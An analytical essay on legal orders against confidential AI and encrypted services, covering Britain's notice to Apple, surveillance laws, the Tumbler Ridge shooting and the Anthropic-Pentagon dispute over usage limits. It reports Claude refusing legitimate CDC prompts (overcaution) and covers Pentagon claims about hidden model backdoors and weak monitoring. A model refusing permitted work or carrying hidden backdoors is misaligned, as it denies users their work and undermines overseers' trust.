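German police tested this assumption in 2003. AN.ON, an anonymity service run by German universities and a regional privacy regulator, passed web traffic through a chain of servers so that no single server could link a user to the site they visited. A court ordered the operators to record visits to one address. They challenged the order but built the recording function in the meantime, and users learned of it in August, when it appeared in the published source code. A higher court then suspended the order, but the service had already recorded one visit, and the police seized the record. All the operators were in Germany,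 and one project wrote the software for the whole chain, so the police could deal with a single group of people.

Signal's recovery system has the same two weaknesses in theory. Intel, AMD, Amazon, the cloud companies that host the enclaves and Signal itself are all American, and Signal writes the code that runs in all three types of enclave. The split protects users if someone breaks one vendor's chip. It would protect them less if a US court ordered Signal to change the code, although Signal publishes its software and the user's phone would have to accept the new version.

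The early uses of multiparty computation had no foreign parties. Denmark's sugar beet farmers held an auction in 2008 using three servers, each run by a different Danish organisation. When the United States collected statistics from its Covid exposure apps, two organisations each held half of the encrypted data, and one of them was a federal health agency. The designers wanted to protect the data from hackers and curious staff, and these partners were a reasonable choice for that purpose.

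Collusion is also hard to detect. A public log may show that a provider has changed the software in an enclave, but two operators who copy their shares to the same disk leave no trace that a user could find. Each operator might even receive an order that looks harmless. One court could require the first company to keep its shares, which are random digits, and another could ask the second company for its shares a month later. The best protection is for each server to delete its shares as soon as it has answered. If reconstructing a prompt takes every share, one operator can put old prompts out of reach by deleting its own. If any two of three servers can reconstruct a prompt, two operators have to delete theirs.

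Homomorphic encryption avoids these problems on the server's side because there is no second server to compel. But Belfort acknowledges that users must still trust the program on their own device, which sees the prompt before encrypting it and holds the key. A company that supplies both the server and that program could be ordered to change the program, as Hushmail could. Having someone else write the program would address this, and it is becoming realistic because Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, have released a complete system that runs on one GPU and that other developers can study and adapt.

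### Parties in different countries

A few working systems spread trust across borders. The League of Entropy, founded in 2019, produces public random numbers. Its founding members included the American company Cloudflare, the University of Chile, and a university and a security company in Switzerland. Each member holds a share of a signing key, and a set number of them must cooperate to produce the next value. People also use the system to encrypt files that nobody can open before a chosen date unless enough members collude. JonDonym, the commercial successor to AN.ON, also spread trust by selling routes through operators in several countries. No public AI service appears to split its prompts among several parties in this way.

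Distance is one obstacle, because two servers that compute on shares must exchange messages constantly. The speeds that Ma and colleagues project for two kinds of network imply that a single pass through BERT-Base, a model far smaller than any current chatbot, takes about 1,100 rounds of messages. Their slower network has a round trip of 4 milliseconds. A round trip between western Europe and the eastern United States takes roughly 80 milliseconds, so the servers would spend about a minute and a half waiting. Adding countries makes this worse. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time for very small models from under a second to several seconds. The pairs of countries that would best resist a government are therefore among the slowest for secret sharing. Homomorphic encryption is hardly affected because it uses a single server.

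A border also matters less if the governments on both sides cooperate. American investigators got Hushmail's email from Canada through a treaty, and US CLOUD Act agreements with Britain and Australia let police skip the treaty process. EU rules that took effect in August 2026 do something similar among member states, so putting one server in France and another in Germany adds less protection than it used to. European privacy regulators accepted split processing only where the countries' authorities do not work together to reassemble the data.

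Police can also run part of an operation in a country whose laws help them. Between 2019 and 2021 the FBI secretly supplied criminals with encrypted phones called Anom, which sent a copy of every message to a server abroad. A court in that country, which the news site 404 Media later identified as Lithuania, authorised the copying, and the FBI received new messages several times a week. Anom was a trap rather than a privacy service under orders, but it shows that agencies in several countries can run a joint operation in secret for more than a year.

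The strongest partners would be companies in countries that distrust each other. A user of servers in Virginia and Shanghai wouldn't need to trust either government, only to believe that the two would not share their data with each other. But American companies would struggle to offer this, because a Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts deals that give Chinese companies access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk, even if the data is encrypted. A neutral third country such as Switzerland is a more likely choice, though its courts also respond to other countries' treaty requests for evidence.

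### Experiments that governments and companies could learn from

Once users have individual keys, Belfort could test its claim cheaply in public. It could publish everything its server holds for one prompt, including the encrypted text and the 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys, and offer a reward to anyone who can read the prompt. Enclave makers cannot run a test like this, because their protection depends on where the machine is and who has physical access to it. Belfort's production release, planned for 2027, would then show whether customers will pay for the privacy.

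Secret sharing still lacks a published trial in which two independent operators in different countries jointly run a model of useful size over a real network, each using software the other did not write, and report the speeds. During the trial, one operator could secretly break the rules, as a company under orders might, to see whether the other noticed.

Testing the legal part requires a real case. If a split service received a valid order and its operators published what each had to hand over, outsiders could see whether the government stopped at the first set of random numbers or went on to the next operator. If a foreign court refused a mutual legal assistance request and published its reasons, that would be better evidence of a border's value than any of the designs.

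## What governments do when a provider cannot comply

If a provider cannot comply with an order because it cannot read its users' conversations, the government can fine the company, ban the design, or demand a service that the police can search. Lavabit's owner closed his email company rather than run such a service. No AI company is publicly known to have faced that choice, so the best evidence comes from Apple, which had made itself unable to read some customers' backups.

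### Britain's notice to Apple

Apple introduced an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection in late 2022. Without it, Apple holds the keys to a customer's iCloud backups, photos and notes, and can decrypt them for the police. When a customer turns it on, the keys stay on the customer's devices, and Apple can hand over the data only in encrypted form.

In early 2025 the UK Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) notes that such a notice makes a company keep the ability to help with warrants but does not itself authorise surveillance. The Washington Post broke the story on 7 February. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the notice reportedly required Apple to be able to supply anything that any customer worldwide had stored on iCloud.

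According to MacRumors' *Apple's Data Encryption Changes in the UK Explained* (2025), new customers in the UK lost access to the setting on 21 February. Apple told customers that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. The change affected ten categories of data, including backups and photos. Fifteen others, such as health records and saved passwords, kept end-to-end encryption, as did iMessage and FaceTime.

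The US government objected to the notice. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about in China. On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' protected data. But on 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new order as limited to UK users. The Financial Times' British sources said that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw its demand. American pressure had apparently protected only users outside Britain.

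Apple had meanwhile gone to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British court that hears surveillance complaints. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the two judges who heard the argument refused (Singh and Johnson, 2025). The tribunal later dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second one in July 2026. Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals are pursuing their own claims.

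Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges who now have both claims, ruled on 19 November that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that confirmation would damage national security. According to Stanciuc's *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026), the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised newspaper briefings about the notice. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) adds that the Home Office said it had investigated the leaks and found no government source, but gave no details of the investigation.

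Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the Attorney General and the Vice President but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

The content of the notice is still secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Two of Apple's five arguments can be heard entirely in public. One is about whether the power covers interception outside the UK. The other, which matters more for AI companies, is about whether a minister can use the power to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

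The British government told Martin (2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*) that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that "the online world is no different". The government also said the notice only requires Apple to keep the ability to help that it has had for years.

### Protected data and withdrawn features

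Apple appears to have effectively complied with the first notice by withdrawing the feature (Martin, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*). But it cannot turn the feature off for customers who already use it. It said in 2025 that it would give them time to turn it off themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts. As of 21 November 2026, it had apparently set no deadline (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). These customers' backups have therefore stayed unreadable to Apple for 21 months, while anyone who signed up later has had no such protection.

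A technical promise can thus survive for data that is already protected, but the provider can still withdraw it for everyone afterwards. Neither Apple nor the Home Office could undo the encryption that customers had already turned on, but the design did not require Apple to keep offering it. Apple can also make existing users choose between keeping the setting and keeping their accounts.

Confidential AI services are more exposed to withdrawal because they keep no conversations. If Meta switched off Incognito Chat in Britain, the police would gain nothing from earlier chats, but people who moved to the ordinary Meta AI would be using a service that Meta can read. Users would at least see the feature disappear, so an order that forces a provider to withdraw a feature leaves them better informed than an order to change the software secretly. Apple, for example, could not legally discuss its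 notice, but it could not remove a setting without customers noticing.

### Laws and bills in six jurisdictions

Other places besides Britain have such powers. The table lists the main laws and bills that could require providers to retain data or give access to it. Most predate AI chatbots, and courts do not appear to have tested any of them against one, so the last column gives the most natural reading of each text.

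| Place | Law or bill | What it could require | Status | Does it reach AI chat services? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Investigatory Powers Act 2016, amended 2024 | Build or keep the ability to supply readable data | In force; Apple's challenge is pending | Probably, because it defines telecommunications operators broadly |
| UK | Online Safety Act 2023 | Scan for child abuse material, including in private messages | In force, but ministers said the regulator would not use this power until scanning was technically feasible | Some, such as chatbots that let users share content with one another |
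| EU | e-Evidence Regulation | Produce or preserve data on an order from another member state | Applies since August 2026 | Arguably, if storing chats is a defining part of the service |
| EU | Proposed regulation on child sexual abuse | Reduce the risk of abuse; the 2022 draft allowed compulsory scanning | Member states dropped compulsory scanning from their position in November 2025, before talks with Parliament | Doubtful, because it targets messaging and hosting |
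| Canada | Bill C-22 | Build access capabilities and retain metadata | The Senate passed it with amendments on 3 December 2026; it is back in the House of Commons | Probably |
| Switzerland | Draft surveillance ordinance | Identify users, keep metadata and remove encryption that the provider applied | The government agreed to rework it after a hostile consultation in 2025; no final version appears to be in force | Probably, for larger services |
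| Australia | Assistance and Access Act 2018 | Help investigators, or build a new ability to help | In force | Yes, it covers electronic services with users in Australia |
| United States | Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act 1994 | Build networks that the police can wiretap | In force | No, it exempts information services |

Canada's bill is the closest to becoming law. The government cut debate short in June to get it through the House, according to Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*. The House text caps the retention of metadata (records of who communicated, when and from where) at six months, according to The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026). A predecessor introduced in 2025 covered any service that creates, stores or processes information electronically, which would include a chatbot.

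The Canadian government says that Bill C-22 requires no backdoors and that providers may decline a requirement that would create a systemic vulnerability, according to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026). *No Compromise*, by the law professor Michael Geist (2026), reports that Apple and Google were among the last witnesses to raise concerns before a Senate committee, and that police groups, at another hearing, had opposed limiting the bill's powers to what is "necessary and proportionate". The committee added those words anyway and tightened the definition of a systemic vulnerability, but it kept compulsory metadata retention, according to Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026).

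On the last day of debate, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to prevent this part of the bill from being used to make a provider decrypt information or weaken its encryption. The Senate rejected the amendment 49 to 13, then passed the bill 58 to 6. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, reports that opponents called the safeguard both unnecessary and harmful to lawful access. Those reasons are hard to reconcile, because if the bill could not be used against encryption, the safeguard would take no power away from the police.

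Proton, the Swiss encrypted email company, launched a chatbot called Lumo in July 2025 and said it would host the service outside Switzerland because of the country's draft ordinance. A provider can thus choose to host a service abroad before a law takes effect, but it then falls under the laws of the country where it puts its servers.

Some laws allow for providers that are technically unable to comply. The e-Evidence Regulation leaves providers free to use encryption and does not require them to decrypt what they hand over. Under the American wiretap law, a phone company need not decrypt a customer's call unless it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. Australia's Act forbids the government from making a company build a "systemic weakness", though critics have complained since 2018 that the definition is narrow. In March 2025, France's National Assembly rejected a proposal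 to make encrypted messaging services give investigators access.

No American federal statute appears to ban a chatbot whose conversations its operator cannot read, but a government could ban one indirectly. Britain's 2024 amendments to the Investigatory Powers Act let ministers require a company to tell them in advance about changes to its service that would affect the government's access to data. The Home Office could therefore learn of a new private mode, and object to it, before customers had used it.

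### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that an internal algorithm had flagged the conversations as a possible warning of violence and that employees had reviewed them. Global News reported that OpenAI decided not to contact the police because it had not found "credible or imminent planning". The company told the police about the account after the shooting, and later said that the shooter had opened a second one.

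Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa. OpenAI told the minister in a letter that it had already made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Under the new rules, it would have referred the account to the police. Families sued in California in April. Lawsuits reported in September claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia has also sued (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

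The case for access is strong here. The company had a warning seven months before eight people died only because it could read the shooter's conversation. If the shooter had used a service like Incognito Chat, nobody at the company could have considered calling the police.

The same case also shows that a provider's access to conversations does not guarantee that it will prevent an attack. OpenAI read the conversations and did not warn anyone, and nobody knows whether a warning would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that were later returned.

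Reporting more people also has a downside. In April 2026 a referral from a chatbot company led to an armed police call-out in Strasbourg, and the public has almost no information about how many referrals companies make or how often they are mistaken, as *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* points out. Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that companies should explain how they decide rather than simply report more people.

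Child protection produces far more referrals than planned violence does. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house once they know about it. OpenAI sent 75,027 of these reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same period of 2024. The increase does not measure a rise in abuse, because more people were using ChatGPT and uploading images to it. To make a report, a company must be able to see the material or receive its systems' findings. Meta has avoided part of the problem by making Incognito Chat text-only, so users cannot upload or generate images there.

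### Filters, other evidence and alarms

Defenders of private AI reply that moderation can run inside the enclave. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* describes two layers in Meta's system. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check prompts and answers and can trigger a refusal on their own. Users who repeatedly try to get round the filters temporarily lose access. Meta sets the thresholds but does not learn which users cross them.

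These filters would miss much of what ordinary moderation misses, including ambiguous requests, violence presented as fiction, and harmful requests that build up over many messages. At Tumbler Ridge, the danger was the user's intent, which a refusal could not have changed. Users can report conversations to Meta, but someone planning an attack won't report their own.

The second reply, from Christakis and Swire, is that investigators have plenty of other evidence. It draws on a longer argument by Swire and two co-authors that police who complain of "going dark" (losing access to evidence because of encryption) overlook a "Golden Age of Surveillance". This reply is good when police already have a suspect but weaker when they are trying to prevent a crime, because they need a reason to look at someone before other records help them.

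A provider could try to satisfy both sides by having the enclave send an alarm when a classifier detects a very serious and likely threat, so that the company receives only the few conversations that triggered it. But a government could order the provider to lower the classifier's threshold or add new subjects. Yahoo's spam filter became a search tool for intelligence agencies, so a provider would find it hard to promise that an alarm for mass shootings would never be used for anything else. Publishing the alarm's code and thresholds would at least make changes visible.

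Whether the rule for chatbots should differ from the rule for messaging is also an open question. Asking a company to remain able to read exchanges with its own product seems a smaller demand than asking it to expose messages between other people. But in both cases the company chose to encrypt, the user chose the encrypted service, and alternatives that the provider can read are available. Christakis and Swire set out both views and conclude that the decision depends on proportionality either way.

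### Knowing less and owing less

The Tumbler Ridge families can point to a flag, a staff review and a ban to show what OpenAI knew. Parents of teenagers who died by suicide have sued OpenAI and Character.AI on similar theories, and Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over a shooting at Florida State University. Christakis and Swire point out that a company that watches more carefully for danger creates more evidence for a future plaintiff or prosecutor.

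A provider that uses an enclave avoids creating evidence that could be used against it in a lawsuit. This incentive is strongest for the conversations most likely to lead to one, which are also those in which a warning might save someone. The child protection law creates a similar incentive, because a provider must report what it knows about but has no duty to search. A legislator could reasonably suspect that a company offering a private mode is protecting itself.

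The protection from liability is incomplete because plaintiffs can still challenge the product's design. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims against Character.AI proceed, partly on the theory that its app was a product with design defects. American courts also sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A provider that built an enclave to protect privacy would have a good defense, but internal emails about avoiding lawsuits would weaken that defense.

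Christakis and Swire think accountability would have to move to the design stage, when a company decides what its model refuses and what its classifiers look for. Regulators could inspect those choices without reading anyone's conversations. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, already works partly this way. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report how often they referred users to crisis services. An enclave could run the procedure and release only the number of referrals.

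Meta's conduct suggests that lower liability doesn't always outweigh other pressures. It ended Instagram's optional encryption five days before announcing Incognito Chat, though no public order required it to, and pointed people who wanted encryption to WhatsApp. Christakis and Swire see the two decisions as a dual strategy of strong privacy on WhatsApp and more moderation on Instagram, where strangers can find one another. If outside commentators are right that the FBI, Interpol and child-safety groups influenced the Instagram decision, governments can sometimes end a provider's technical inability to comply without using a legal power.

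### Rulings and launches to watch

The British tribunal's 2027 hearing is the most important test now scheduled. If the judges decide that a minister cannot use a notice to regulate the security a company offers, a provider could launch a private AI service in Britain with much less fear of having to withdraw it. If they decide that a minister can, every such service there could operate only as long as the Home Office tolerated it. If they decide only that the notice to Apple was disproportionate in the circumstances, the larger question will remain open.

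If a provider in Canada refused to build something because it would create a systemic vulnerability, and the dispute became public, the outcome would show whether the exception for such vulnerabilities has any force. Courts hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases may decide whether a chatbot company has a duty to warn. If they find that the duty arises only when staff have seen a threat, companies will have a stronger reason not to look for threats. If they find that it also covers what a company could have found out, private modes will become legally risky.

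Anyone can also track where companies offer these services. Meta, Apple and OpenAI could publish a list of the countries where their private AI modes are available, with the date of every withdrawal. A gag order might stop them from explaining a withdrawal, but customers would notice it anyway. If private chat stayed available in Britain, Canada and Australia for several years while its operators could give no readable messages in response to warrants, that would be good evidence that governments will tolerate providers that cannot comply. A law that expressly protected the design, as Woo's amendment would have done for encryption, would be better evidence because it would also bind the next government.

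## Promises about how AI is used

Enclaves and customer-held keys stop a provider from seeing what its customers do. A lab that promises to keep its models out of certain uses needs some of that visibility, because it can't refuse a use it doesn't know about. The customer may also be the government that wants the promise broken. This happened in 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the lawsuits that followed are the best evidence so far on whether a lab can bind itself to such a promise.

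### Schelling on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why someone might want fewer options. Others will press a negotiator who is free to give way, so "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". A general who burns the bridge behind the army can't retreat, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to try to frighten the army into running.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises. He imagined a kidnapper who wants to free the victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but nothing would hold them to it once they were free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something disgraceful, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim talked. He also pointed out that companies benefit from the fact that they can be sued, since few people would sign a contract with a firm that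 could break it freely.

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it is impossible, harmful to the promiser or visible. The burned bridge makes retreat impossible, and the victim's confession means that talking would harm the victim. Visibility mostly works by adding to the harm, since a company loses little by breaking a promise if nobody finds out.

A promise about how AI is used is harder to make credible than a promise of confidentiality because it depends on two parties. The lab promises the public that it will maintain limits on use, and the customer promises the lab to respect them. If the customer breaks its promise, the model can be used for something the lab ruled out, even if the lab kept its own promise.

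### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 they have had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

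The commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov's safeguards are weaker. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

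For a long time the Pentagon did not object to these limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put similar language into all its AI contracts.

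Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. His reason for the weapons limit was that Anthropic's testing had convinced the company that Claude was not reliable enough to use where a mistake could kill people.

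The Pentagon argued that the military answers to an elected president and to the law, and should not also have to answer to a supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander could reasonably object to making that call during a battle. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any part in military decisions beyond the usage policy.

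On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March.

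These measures made keeping the promise expensive. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about working with it, and the company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In Schelling's terms, Anthropic had staked its reputation by stating its limits publicly, and had then shown that it would accept large losses to keep them. This openness made the promise credible, but Lin concluded that the publicity was also the main reason for the punishment.

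### No kill switch

Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo. He described Claude as a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and warned that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a war.

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations about how the Pentagon runs Claude. Anthropic only supplies the model to the department or to a main contractor. Once the model is running on their systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. The model doesn't change by itself, and nobody can patch it like ordinary software. Each new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before approving it. The government offered no contrary evidence, and by the summer it had largely dropped its argument about backdoors.

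Anthropic therefore could not have handed over the Pentagon's prompts even if a foreign court had ordered it to, which is the kind of technical inability a privacy engineer would want. The same inability kept it from enforcing its own limits. Lin described the usage policy as purely contractual, because Anthropic cannot enforce it technologically or see how the Pentagon uses Claude. If an officer had used Claude to sort through the phone records of a whole American city, Anthropic would have learned of it only if somebody leaked it.

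In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. News reports indicated that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role of its technology in the operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company attributed the episode to a misunderstanding. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working, although asking a contractor was almost the only way Anthropic could find out how the military used Claude.

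### One company, two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

The first law, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet that definition, and that the government had punished it for its speech in violation of the First Amendment and should have given it a hearing first. Lin pointed to the government's own conduct. In one meeting, Hegseth had threatened to treat the company both as essential to national defence and as a threat to it. On 4 March, while the designation was pending, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Agencies were later discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon,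 was already deploying it, according to news reports. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, doesn't mention an adversary in its definition, and challenges under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation a "spectacular overreach", but the judges also worried about relying on a black-box model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block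 US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that somebody will sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that this list describes spies and saboteurs. Katsas used the dictionary definitions, under which to manipulate is to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and to deny is to decline to grant or allow it, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.) Katsas accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but wrote that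 the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Katsas's answer on the kill switch matters most for technical design. Anthropic said it had no kill switch. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training each time it makes a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic's lack of access to the copy already running made no difference, because the military would want the next version and Anthropic would train it.

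Henderson, in dissent, read the same verbs as covering deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. Henderson wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Any company that replaced Anthropic would then have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same designation.

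The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. The courts did disagree about the facts behind the free-speech claim. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against public criticism, while Katsas found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Unless a higher court changes them, the rulings together let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but do not let it bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

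On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). The full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

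### Keeping control or giving it up

These cases leave a lab with two bad options. If it keeps control over its models after delivering them, a government can order it to use that control or treat the control as a threat. If it gives up control, its limits on use are only contract terms, which the customer can break without the lab knowing.

The government punished Anthropic for the control it kept over future versions of Claude, even though it had given up control of the deployed model. Anthropic could not have given up the remaining control without ceasing to develop Claude. Accepting the Pentagon's terms might not have ended the government's suspicion. During the California case, the government said that, whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its own moral and policy judgements. A lab cannot easily disprove that because models are hard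 to audit.

A lab could try to build its limits into the model by training it to refuse. The refusals would work on any network, however isolated, without monitoring by the lab. In Schelling's terms, this comes close to burning the bridge. But a customer that holds the model's parameters can usually train the refusals away with modest effort. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had good reason to send, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. A model asked to match names against a list would have even more trouble telling whether the list holds foreign spies or American protesters.

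If a lab publishes its model's parameters, as several developers of open models do, no government can make the lab switch off the copies other people already have or add a backdoor to them. But the lab also can't stop people from using those copies however they like.

### OpenAI keeps its hands on the system

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause that Anthropic had refused, and said its limits would hold for other reasons.

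OpenAI's explanation was mostly about how its models would be deployed. The Pentagon would reach them only through the cloud, so nobody could load them onto a drone. OpenAI would run its own safety systems, including classifiers it could update, and would alone decide what those systems do. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would stay involved. The company said this would let it verify independently that nobody crossed its limits, and contrasted its approach with that of labs that relied mainly on usage policies, the obvious example being Anthropic.

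OpenAI published parts of the contract, which critics soon examined. Under the first version, the system would not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, and its directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each shot. The passage on surveillance listed laws that the Pentagon would follow, including Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence collection abroad. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argued that the order has long given agencies a way to gather Americans' communications from outside the country. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, pointed out that the published text gave OpenAI no free-standing right to forbid a lawful use, the right Anthropic had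 wanted.

Altman admitted that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI negotiated additions to the contract within days. The new text rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers, one of the gaps in existing law that worried Anthropic. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a further change to the contract. The Electronic Frontier Foundation still objected to words like "intentionally", because agencies often describe the collection of Americans' data as incidental. OpenAI responded to the worry about changing policies by saying that the contract refers to the laws and directives as they stood when it was signed. It also said it could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke it.

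Amodei was harsher in a leaked internal memo, where he called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He later apologised for the memo's tone. Anthropic was a competitor that had just lost the customer, but the criticism has some substance, because most of the difference between a forbidden use and a permitted one lies outside the text that a classifier processes.

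Because OpenAI runs the model, it can notice a pattern of requests and refuse them, which Anthropic could not do. It also has much more power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic ever had, and that power was the danger Michael's memo described. Yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI and excluded Anthropic. The appeals court attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The Pentagon seems to treat a supplier's control over its model as a security risk when the supplier says it may use that control.

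OpenAI says that it has full discretion over its safety systems, and the Pentagon says that it has access for all lawful purposes. If a classifier blocked a request that the Pentagon's lawyers considered lawful, either OpenAI or the Pentagon would have to give way. Nobody outside can tell how OpenAI would use its discretion, and the dispute would probably be classified. OpenAI's promise to the public therefore depends on a few cleared employees, who could not tell the public that the company had broken it.

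### What attestation could show about use

Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of the software it is running, could reduce this reliance on trust. The statement could cover the model, the classifiers and their refusal thresholds. A lab, or an inspector acting for Congress, could then confirm that the Pentagon was running the approved model with its filters on, without seeing any prompts.

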